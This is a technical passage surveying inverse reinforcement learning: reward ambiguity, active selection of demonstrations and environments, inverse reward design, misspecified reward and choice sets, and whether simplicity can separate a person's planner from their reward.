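Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, A or B, and at each step can either stay or go through the door to the other room. It gets a reward of 1 if the step ends in B and 0 if it ends in A. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

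| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q∗ | Shaped Q∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Go from A to B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |

The original reward describes an agent that likes being in B, while the shaped reward describes one that likes arriving in B, hates leaving it, and gets nothing from being there. Both agents go to B and stay. In each room, the better action's value is exactly 1 higher than the other's under either reward, so under softmax choice the two agents also choose the worse action equally often.

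Whether the candidates would predict different behaviour in another house depends on which inputs the designer gives the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets rewards depend on the state, the action and the next state. Shaping then preserves the optimal policies in every MDP with the same states and discount factor, because the shaping formula contains no transition probabilities.

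Many learners use rewards that depend only on the state and the action, so the agent gets its 10 for trying to go from A to B, whether or not it arrives. Suppose the door jams on A's side, so that an agent in A can no longer leave. The two rewards, which predicted the same behaviour while the door worked, now predict different behaviour. Under the original reward, an agent in B should stay there, because staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 9. Under the shaped reward, it should go to A and push at the jammed door for ever, because that is worth −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80 and staying is worth 0.

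#### Only in the observed environment

The two explanations of the woman's detour at the park gate, that she dislikes grass or that she likes pavement, also agree only where the learner watched her. If she chooses by softmax, how often she takes the detour shows how strongly she prefers it, which helps a little. The detour's value exceeds that of crossing the lawn by 0.99 if the lawn has a reward of −2, and by 0.90 if each stretch of pavement has a reward of +1. With β = 1 she would take the detour 73% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so a very long record would separate them. But if each stretch of pavement has a reward of 1.053, the difference is also 0.99, and no record from this gate can distinguish that candidate from the lawn candidate. Only a change to the park, such as paving the lawn, could do so.

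#### Wherever the agent could go

If a park has no mud, the weight that a candidate reward function puts on mud doesn't affect how probable it makes each of the walker's routes. Candidates that differ only in that weight therefore keep the same relative probabilities they had in the prior, however long the learner watches. To tell them apart, the learner has to observe her somewhere with mud. Her staying out of a muddy place that she could have entered also counts as evidence.

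### Is the ambiguity harmless?

Skalse and colleagues say that when two rewards lead to the same behaviour, it often doesn't matter which is right, and they give an exact test for this. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data would reveal about a reward R, and let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. In the park example, watching the woman's choices at the gate is enough to compute the best route through the same gate, but not the best route after the paving.

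So the objection holds as long as the environment stays the same, but then the learner hardly needs a reward. Amin and colleagues point out that an agent that faces the same task repeatedly can keep copying the first demonstration. The ambiguity does harm when the agent has to act in a new environment.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations and then acted in 1,000 new environments with the same true reward but different transition probabilities. When the training environments varied widely, a learner that inferred a reward from only one of them had a worst-case loss of 0.244, compared with 0.200 for copying the expert's policy. A learner that chose which environments to see the expert in had a loss of 0.126. An inferred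 reward therefore may not transfer better than a copied policy if all the demonstrations come from one environment.

### Choosing the next walk

A learner that can choose what to observe should look for situations in which its candidates disagree. Suppose the walker now has a second choice, between 4 steps with one cell of grass and 8 steps with none. The long route leads by 1 if her grass weight is −5 and trails by 1 if it is −3. Starting from the posterior after the first walk, and again with β = 1, the possible results are:

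| Grass weight | Before the second walk | Chance of the long route | After a long route | After a short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.074 |
| −1 | 0.192 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.301 |
| −3 | 0.378 | 0.269 | 0.259 | 0.454 |
| −5 | 0.384 | 0.731 | 0.716 | 0.170 |

Either result moves −3 and −5 well apart. About seven walks of this kind would do the work of the 180 detours.

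The expected information gain (EIG) expresses the value of an observation as a number. It uses entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally probable candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain one has an entropy of 0. The gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the observation, weighting each possible result o by its probability:

EIG = H(R) − Σₒ P(o) H(R | o)

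Before the second walk, the entropy is 1.72 bits. A long route (probability 0.39) would lower it to 0.99 bits, and a short one (probability 0.61) would raise it to 1.75. The weighted average is 1.45 bits, so the expected gain is 0.27 bits.

The same quantity has another form, which is often easier to compute:

EIG = H(o) − Σᵢ pᵢ H(o | Rᵢ)

The first term measures how unpredictable the walker's choice is. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew her reward. Here the terms are 0.97 and 0.70.

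Watching the first walk again has a higher expected gain, 0.33 bits, because the weight of −1 still has a probability of 0.192 and the first walk tests that weight well. If the only aim is to distinguish −3 from −5, the expected gain is 0.16 bits for the second walk and 0.008 bits for the first.

Which walk to watch depends on what the learner will use the reward for. The robot described earlier had to take her either over one cell of grass or round it with 4 extra steps, the same choice she faces in the second walk, and its expected loss was 0.38. If the robot watches the second walk, it will go round if she takes the long route and cross if she takes the short one, which cuts the expected loss to 0.24. If it watches the first walk again, it will cross whatever she does, so the expected loss stays at 0.38. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines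 the information gain of new evidence relative to the intended use of the reward, and recommends the evidence with the largest gain in the worst case.

### Generalised binary search

Melo and Lopes use a measure of disagreement that needs only each candidate's optimal actions. Their learner starts from the finite sample of rewards described earlier, with duplicates merged, and asks an expert what to do in one state at a time. For each state x and action a, a candidate counts as +1 if a is optimal and −1 if it isn't. The learner averages these numbers over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the highest average for any action:

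W(x) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ hᵢ(x, a)

W is 1 when all the candidates share an optimal action and much lower when they are split. The learner asks the expert about the state with the lowest W. If we treat the two walks as two states, W is 0.91 for the first and 0.23 for the second, so the learner asks about the second. After the expert answers, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by a high number if the answer is optimal under that candidate and by a low number if not, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

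With two equally probable groups of candidates, each answer would ideally eliminate half of them, as in a binary search through a dictionary. Melo and Lopes proved that the learner identifies the right one of |H| candidates with a probability above 1 − δ after

t ≥ (1/λ) log(|H|/δ)

questions. The number λ depends on how often the expert errs and on how evenly the available questions can split the candidates. Take two actions, an expert who errs 10% of the time, a learner that assumes 20%, and questions that split the candidates well. Then λ is 0.094, and the bound for δ = 0.05 is about 100 questions for 500 candidates and 180 for a million.

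The bound has three strict conditions. Each candidate must have exactly one optimal action in each state. Any two states must be linked by a chain in which the optimal action changes for at most one candidate at each link. The learner must also overestimate the expert's error rate, since λ falls to zero when the estimate is exact. The learner saves queries because the list is restricted. If the list contained a reward for every possible policy, the chain condition would fail, and the learner would have to ask about every state because an answer about one state would not generalise to any other.

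Melo and Lopes gave the learner the exact error rate and used problems with several optimal actions per state, so the bound did not cover their experiments. The method still worked well. With 500 candidates, always including the true one, it needed about 10 questions in a driving task with 16,875 states. It needed about 20 questions in a maze with only 900 states, probably because many of the maze's candidates led to the same policy in most states.

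### A designer's reward as evidence

People sometimes write a reward function instead of demonstrating what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no sensible value for it. A reward that penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour in every place she had in mind, so the robot should consider it just as likely as the written one to be what she meant.

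The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward w̃ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true reward w∗:

P(w̃ | w∗) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of a robot that follows w̃)

Suppose a designer tests a robot only on the first grass walk and writes −3 for grass. Her other options were 0, −1 and −5, and the robot always takes the better route, or picks either with equal probability if they tie. With β = 1 and equal priors, the posterior for her intended weight is 0.06 for 0, 0.19 for −1, 0.36 for −3 and 0.38 for −5. The weight she wrote isn't the most probable, because −5 would have made the robot take the same route.

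To normalise the likelihood, the learner must sum a term for every reward the designer might have written, and each term requires solving a forward problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of the possible rewards. The other solves the training environment for the written reward, treats the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs maximum entropy IRL on them.

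Their robot then planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior. On test maps where 5% of the cells were lava, it entered lava far less often than a robot that planned with the written reward as given. The method also worked when the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each cell, although it worked less well when the designer had defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier.

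Adding 100 to the reward of every state under one candidate doesn't change what that candidate recommends, but it matters when planning for the worst case, because that candidate is then never the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each candidate's rewards from a common reference point, the average features of the behaviour in training. Their robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold, and they expected to deal with this by asking the designer further questions.

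#### Asking the designer to choose

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes how a learner can ask a person to choose between rewards. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She corrects her reward until the program picks the right flight, a direct one for $7, and doesn't notice that she has left out night flights. The learner then asks her to choose between two rewards, one leading to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 night flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but choosing the $8 one shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

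The learner considers a million candidates for the true reward, but the rewards it offers the designer come from a pool of only 100. To score an answer, it must evaluate the behaviour from each offered reward under each candidate. It therefore solves 100 forward problems in advance and stores the resulting trajectories. It can then evaluate the behaviour under any candidate by adding up that candidate's rewards along the stored trajectories, without solving a forward problem for any of the million.

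It picks each question by expected information gain. There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from 100, so it builds the question one reward at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. In tests, this did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions.

Mindermann and colleagues used two simulated problems, the flights and a 10 by 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects, and measured the loss in 100 new environments. In a test with 10,000 candidates, asking the designer to choose from a short random list beat the original method after as few as five answers. A designer who chooses from the full list keeps picking rewards that lead to the best behaviour in training, so her answers soon add no new information. With a short list, she has to compare inferior options. Questions chosen by information gain did better still, especially later, when random questions rarely helped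 resolve the remaining uncertainty.

The designers in these tests were simulated and followed the assumed likelihood exactly, so the results don't show how well real people would answer. Questions of this kind also can't determine the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so Alice's comparisons of rewards would reveal nothing about lava.

### Changing the task

A learner that can change the task can also deal with such features. In their setting with private and task rewards, Amin and colleagues consider an agent that designs its own tasks. One reference state has a reward of zero, and in every other state the person can either stay for ever or move to the reference state for ever. If she stays, her private reward there plus the task's reward must be at least zero, and if she leaves, the sum must be at most zero. The agent then sets the task's reward to the middle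 of the remaining range and has her choose again.

Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. For private rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. The number of demonstrations needed grows as log(1/ε) for an accuracy of ε. The result assumes that the person never errs and that the agent can set any task.

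Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the agent doesn't choose. The agent proposes a policy for each new task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy makes a mistake, meaning that it loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every reward still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. They proved that with d features the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks there are. For five features and ε = 0.1, that is about 270. They also proved that no method can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d log(1/ε).

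The agent may never find the true reward this way. If the tasks are all alike, many rewards remain possible, but they all lead to acceptable behaviour. When the ambiguity matters in a new task, the agent makes a mistake and learns from it. This is a good answer to the objection that ambiguity is harmless, provided that no single mistake is a disaster.

### Active learning from imperfect experts

Two related papers, from 2024 and 2025, improve on older ways of choosing where an expert should start a demonstration. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) extends expected information gain to whole trajectories, since it is easier for a person to drive for a while than to label hundreds of separate moments.

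They compared it with a 2023 rule that chooses demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Their test grid had a "jail", a cell that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert acts at random. The older rule therefore chose a demonstration from the jail every time, and the learner learned nothing. That rule used only the first term of the second formula for information gain. In the jail the second term is just as large, because the expert would be equally unpredictable if the learner knew the reward, so the gain is zero.

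In the grid experiments, the learner gained more from a whole trajectory than from an answer about one state. But it did better than with a trajectory when it could ask about the same number of states and choose each one separately. The better option therefore depends on how much of the expert's time each takes.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate learning the reward from learning to act well, the same distinction used to choose which grass walk to watch. Their method, PAC-EIG, targets information about whether the learner's current policy makes a serious mistake in some state. It stops once the policy is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

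They proved an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed when the expert follows the softmax formula, and describe it as the first such guarantee for noisy experts. Melo and Lopes's bound also allows for errors, but it concerns picking the right candidate from a list, whereas this one concerns the policy's loss. The bound is far too high to be useful for planning. With 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it is about nine trillion demonstrations.

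In practice the method needed very few questions. On random 10 by 10 grids with two possible starting points, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the same standard within 50 questions, each about a single state. Rules that chose questions to learn about the reward itself did worse on these grids, because they also selected states the agent would never visit. On 8 by 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, the advantage disappeared, and Brown, Cui and Niekum's older rule of choosing the state with the highest value at risk did about as well.

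### Choosing the environment

If two rewards predict the same behaviour in every state of an environment, changing the starting point cannot distinguish them. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose among environments with different transition probabilities. Earlier work had proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine a reward, but had not shown how to choose them.

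For each environment, the learner calculates how much the expert's behaviour would change if each combination of reward weights changed slightly. It then chooses the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the combinations whose values are still most uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen this way gave the same worst-case loss as 100 demonstrations from taking the mazes in turn.

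The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which reveals that all the open cells have the same reward. The method's guarantee requires a warm-up in which the learner goes through all the environments in turn, but in the mazes it learned faster without the warm-up.

The tests used small problems, linear rewards and an expert whose β was given to the learner. The guarantee for a new environment also includes an error that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This error comes from combinations of weights that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones. For example, if none of the hundred mazes contains mud, even a thousand demonstrations will give the learner no information about mud's weight in the reward.

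## When the true explanation is not in the set

Most of the methods described so far assume that the agent's true reward is on the list of candidates, or close to one that is. Suppose the walker in the grass example doesn't mind grass, but is afraid of a dog that often runs loose on the lawn. The designer has listed four candidate weights for a cell of grass (0, −1, −3 and −5) but hasn't considered that the walker might be avoiding a dog.

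On ten walks the dog is out, and she goes round the lawn every time. With β = 1, this record has probability 0.83 under the weight −3 and 0.997 under −5, so both fit well. Their posterior probabilities are 0.46 and 0.54, and the learner is almost certain that she dislikes grass. The average weight is −4.1. On a day when the lawn is empty, a robot that acts on this average takes her round it, expecting to save her the equivalent of about 6 steps, but the detour adds 2 steps to her walk. If the dog were lying on the pavement instead, the robot would lead her straight to it.

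### Why Bayes' rule never tests the whole set

Bayes' rule divides each candidate's score by the sum of all the scores. If every likelihood were a thousand times smaller, the sum would shrink by the same factor and the posterior would not change. The posterior probabilities add to 1, so no probability is left for the possibility that every candidate is wrong. With more data, the posterior concentrates on whichever candidate predicts the behaviour best, even if it predicts poorly.

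Suppose that on ten further walks the dog is at home, and she crosses the lawn every time. After all twenty walks, the learner assigns a probability of 0.9998 to the weight of −1. That weight makes the two routes equally good, so it gives each route a 50% chance on every walk, although anyone who knew where the dog was could predict every choice. A candidate with a weight of 0 for grass and −6 for meeting the dog would make the twenty walks about 246,000 times as probable as the weight of −1 does.

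The denominator of Bayes' rule shows when the fit is bad. It is the probability of the record under the whole set of candidates, before any of the record is seen. After the first ten walks it is 0.46, which is excellent. After all twenty it is about 2.4 in ten million, a quarter of what a learner would get by treating each walk as a coin toss. A learner that tracked this number would notice the bad fit, but only after seeing her on days without the dog.

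Some methods test a whole class of explanations directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an agent that maximises its utility minus an information cost. The paper derives a set of linear inequalities that have a solution exactly when some utility and some information cost explain the agent's actions across several environments. If they have no solution, nothing in the class fits. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since the ten walks with the dog out are consistent with a dislike of grass.

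### Inferring beta together with the reward

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that makes the same mistake as the learner in the park. A person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry things lower.

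*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) computes a joint posterior over rewards and β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks the best action. If the true reward is in the set, the person's behaviour looks close to optimal under at least one candidate, and a high β fits best. If the true reward is missing, her behaviour tends to look erratic under every candidate. The robot can therefore flag that the true reward may be missing when the most probable β is below a threshold for every candidate. All the weight vectors must have the same norm so that their values of β are comparable.

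On the twenty walks with and without the dog, the best β for the grass weights 0, −3 and −5 is zero. The weight of −1 is an exception because it makes the two routes equally good, so every β fits equally well. The learner would need to observe a walk with a different trade-off before it could flag that the true explanation is not in the set.

A low β also limits the damage automatically. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, so the robot ignores an input it can't explain.

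#### Demonstrations with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, passing over a laptop. The robot's rewards had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Each weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1. Rescaling the weight vectors to the same length and dropping duplicates left 19 candidates. The robot scored each candidate with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, making 171 combinations. It approximated the softmax denominator with 1,500 sample trajectories.

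| What the participants tried to do | Feature in the set? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right candidate with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear candidate, and a low β for all of them |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, the laptop candidate with a high β; from others, a low β for all |
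| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear candidate from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

The first two results are what the method should produce. In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot wrongly became confident that people were steering around the laptop. The learner in the park made the same kind of mistake after the ten walks with the dog out. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, because the other participants had gone straight past the laptop.

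The fourth case is a false alarm. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along its path, so the optimal demonstration was to lower the cup to table height immediately and then slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like poor performance. A low β can therefore mean that the reward is missing from the set, or only that people don't act as the softmax formula assumes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two.

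#### Corrections in real time

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. The joint calculation is too slow for this, so the robot estimates β from the effort behind each push:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u∗‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u∗ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ sets how heavily effort counts. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u∗ and the estimate is high. Someone who shoves the arm sideways and lowers it slightly uses far more force than the lowering required, so the estimate is low and the robot changes its weights very little.

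In a separate study, 12 participants corrected the arm when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The researchers tested each problem with and without the relevant feature available to the robot. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β came significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. The method can't be expected to do more, because a robot that discards a correction still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

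The biggest limitation Bobu and colleagues identify is that the method works less well as the set of candidates gets richer. An unusual demonstration stands out when there are 19 candidates, but a set of millions will often contain one that explains it as a slightly noisy attempt at something else. Only many varied inputs can then reveal that the true explanation is missing, since a wrong candidate may explain any one of them but is unlikely to explain them all.

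### Options the person never had

Even when the true reward is on the list, a learner can infer the wrong one if it is mistaken about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

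The error comes from the softmax denominator, which sums a term for every available option. If a hedge blocked the way across the lawn, the walker had only one route, so every grass weight gives her detour a probability of 1 and the walk is no evidence about which weight is right. A learner that assumes she could have taken the shortcut would treat the detour as evidence that she minds grass.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on four grids with lava. The simulated person chose the best path from her own list of options, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different list. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list.

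| Was the best path open to the person? | The robot's list of her options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and includes extra ones | −0.001 |
| No | Includes extra ones | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and includes extra ones | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. Swapping the two lists turns one kind of mistake into the other and reverses the sign of the regret, so the first two rows mirror each other. The worst case in the last row had a regret of 24.7, about 15 times the largest regret in the row above.

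Suppose, for example, that the walker dislikes grass and has three routes of equal length, which cross 0, 2 and 4 cells of it. Workmen have closed the route without grass, so she takes the one with 2 cells. A learner with β = 1 compares a grass weight of −3 with one of +3. If it thinks her options were 0 and 2 cells, her choice is about 400 times as probable under +3, and it wrongly concludes that she likes grass. If it also includes the route with 4 cells, her choice is equally probable under both weights, so it is no longer evidence that she likes grass.

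Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list of options that the person may have considered. That would not have helped in their fifth grid, where the robot's list was already too long. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had considered others too, and its regret was 0.67. The researchers drew the lists for the other four grids at random, so the paper's averages don't show how often the options that real people overlook would lead to serious errors.

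### A wrong model of how the agent decides

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the term "behavioural misspecification" for cases where the agent does not choose as the model assumes. The method still returns a well-defined reward in these cases, but it may not be the agent's.

Some errors of this kind do little harm. Using the wrong β, for example, only rescales the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues prove that if a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as that behaviour does. The demonstrator's systematic mistakes are harder to deal with, because the reward that best explains them may be far from the true one.

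#### Agents who change their minds

One systematic mistake is to overvalue rewards that are near. Evans and colleagues model it with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 0.2 per day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as $91.67. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days ($15.28 against $14.29). A person who plans to wait for the $110 therefore changes her mind after 30 days and takes the $100. This reversal can't happen under the exponential discounting in an MDP.

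In the paper's main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose k = 1, the café is worth 10 to her and the doughnut is worth 5. The shop is three moves away, and the café is two moves beyond it. A longer route to the café avoids the shop and takes six moves.

| Where she is | Doughnut | Café, past the shop | Café, the longer way |
|---|---|---|---|
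| At the start | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| Outside the shop | 5 | 3.33 | – |

Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a Naive agent. She plans as if she will always weigh her options as she does now, so she takes the direct route and then gives in to the doughnut. Beth, a Sophisticated agent with the same preferences, predicts that she would give in on the direct route. She compares a doughnut (1.25) with the longer route to the café (1.43) and takes the longer route.

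A learner that assumes consistent planning infers that Alice prefers doughnuts, while one that correctly models her as Naive infers that she prefers the café. If the doughnut is worth 5, the café must be worth more than 7.5, because she set off for it, and less than 15, because she stopped at the doughnut shop on the way.

False beliefs lead to similar errors. Beth's longer route also passes a noodle bar, which is closed. She may have been heading there, not knowing it was closed, and then settled for the café.

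#### Pairing rewards with decision procedures

To consider such explanations, the learner needs candidates that combine a reward with a way of making decisions. Evans and colleagues define each candidate as a complete agent with beliefs, utilities, a type (Naive, Sophisticated or non-discounting), a discount strength k and a noise level. They put the continuous quantities on a grid and compute the posterior by enumerating every combination.

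Pairing makes the set much larger. Five possible utilities for each of three restaurants give 125 rewards. Five discount strengths for each of the two discounting types, plus no discounting, give 11 options. Five levels of noise and five degrees of belief that the noodle bar is open bring the number of decision procedures to 275, and the number of candidates to 34,375. Each candidate has its own forward problem, and ordinary value iteration won't solve it for agents who discount hyperbolically, because it assumes that the agent will later choose what it now considers best.

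In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and took the longer way to the café on a third trip. A model without inconsistent discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise. The full model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Neither figure is far above half, and the judges' figure has a margin of error of seven points. The result is better evidence that an agent's most frequent choice need not be its preferred one than that the model can identify the preferred choice.

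#### Good predictions from the wrong reward

The right candidate can also be less probable than a wrong one when its model of planning is slightly off. Suppose a man swims lengths every morning for 99 days and races on the hundredth. Under one candidate, he enjoys swimming lengths, and the probability is 0.99 for each morning in the pool and 0.01 for the race. Under the other, which is correct, he wants to win the race, but the model of how people train is a little rough and gives a probability of 0.94 to what he does on each of the 100 days. The likelihoods are 0.0037 and 0.0021, so the wrong candidate is 1.8 times as probable. If the organisers then offered him a medal without the training, a robot that relied on the wrong candidate would turn it down so that he could keep swimming lengths.

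Delay can also mislead a learner. Someone who plans consistently would finish a dull report at once or not at all, since waiting only postpones the benefit. A learner that assumes such planning treats each day of delay as evidence that the person doesn't care about the report, and when she finishes it on the last night, the learner can only explain this as noise. Inconsistent discounting explains both the delay and the late effort.

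Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes he simply likes smoking may predict his behaviour very well, perhaps in every situation a researcher could arrange. If so, no experiment on his behaviour would distinguish this explanation from addiction.

### Can simplicity pick out the right pair?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) argues that a learner cannot solve this problem by allowing every possible way of making decisions and choosing the simplest explanation. The paper calls a way of making decisions a planner, p, which turns a reward R into a policy p(R). The learner must split the person's policy into the right planner and the right reward. The argument has four premises.

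#### Behaviour reveals only the policy

Mindermann and Armstrong give the learner the best possible data: the person's complete policy and a perfect model of the environment. The learner can then predict everything she will do, so watching her longer adds no information. The private-reward setting that Amin and colleagues studied was more favourable, because the person always acted optimally and new tasks could reveal what she wanted.

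The premise that observers see only behaviour holds unless the learner starts with assumptions that connect evidence such as speech or brain scans to preferences. When people say that they regret smoking, their speech is itself behaviour, and to use it as evidence a learner must assume something about when people describe their own motives correctly. Neuroscientists can study how people's brains reach decisions, but a brain scan doesn't by itself show which part of the brain holds the person's values.

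#### Many pairs give the same policy

For any reward at all, some planner turns it into the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward. The following pairs all fit a walker who goes round the grass:

| Planner | Reward | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | −1 per step, −3 per cell of grass | Take her round the grass |
| Takes the worst route | +1 per step, +3 per cell of grass | Take her across the grass |
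| Goes round whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 otherwise | Copy her |

In the second row, crossing totals 4 + 6 = 10 and going round totals 6, so a perfect minimiser goes round. The same construction works for every pair of planner p and reward R. If p produces the observed policy from R, then a planner that does the opposite of p produces the same policy from −R.

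Mindermann and Armstrong show how much loss this ignorance can cause. Whatever policy a robot follows, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

A designer can leave out perfect minimisers, since nobody thinks people plan that way. Softmax methods already do this by requiring β to be at least zero. Without that requirement, −β with the reward −R would give every choice the same probability as β with R. But the requirement is the designer's assumption, and Mindermann and Armstrong's point is that some assumption of this kind has to come from outside the data. Excluding the three absurd planners in the table would also leave countless variants, such as one that minimises reward only on Tuesdays.

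#### The absurd pairs are almost as simple as any other

Mindermann and Armstrong measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program can run the planner from the simplest pair that fits the policy on that pair's reward to get the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into the third or fourth pair in the table. These pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Turning a pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs.

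This premise depends on the programming language. The intended pair would be by far the simplest in a language that abbreviates it to a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong restrict the claim to languages that can express the extra steps in at most c bits, for some small c, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

A pair that is almost as simple as another can still be much less probable. The standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so 20 extra bits make a pair about a million times less probable. Even three extra bits, which make it eight times less probable, could be enough for some purposes. If R and −R were the only possibilities, with probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9, the average reward would be 7/9 of R, and a robot that maximized it would act exactly as if it were maximizing R. So the third premise doesn't defeat Occam's razor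 if the intended pair is the simplest.

#### The intended pair is not the simplest

Mindermann and Armstrong offer this premise as a conjecture and give three reasons for it. First, the intended pair has to specify how far each decision falls short of the best one, which takes a great deal of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of their biases would have to include such details. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and even with themselves when the questions are reordered, so choosing one account adds more information. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple account without success.

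The first reason is weak because it shows only that the intended pair is complex, and the person's policy is extremely complex too. If people have something like goals and pursue them with a flawed planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those two parts. The absurd pairs in the table would then be longer, since each needs that program plus a few lines. An argument similar to the original one would suggest that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics, because a complete list of events plus the law "these events happen" also fits everything we observe.

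A defender of the conjecture can answer that the intended pair implies a measure of bias for every situation, which the policy alone does not supply. Unless some short program can compute those biases from the policy, the intended pair must be longer than the policy. Physicists are also in a better position, because predicting every possible experiment would give them most of what they want from a theory, while predicting every possible action would still not show which actions were mistakes.

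The fourth premise is the least secure, since nobody has shown whether such a short program exists. Without that premise, the argument doesn't prove that simplicity fails, but it still leaves anyone who relies on simplicity with no reason to expect the simplest account of a human brain to divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

### Assumptions that restore inference

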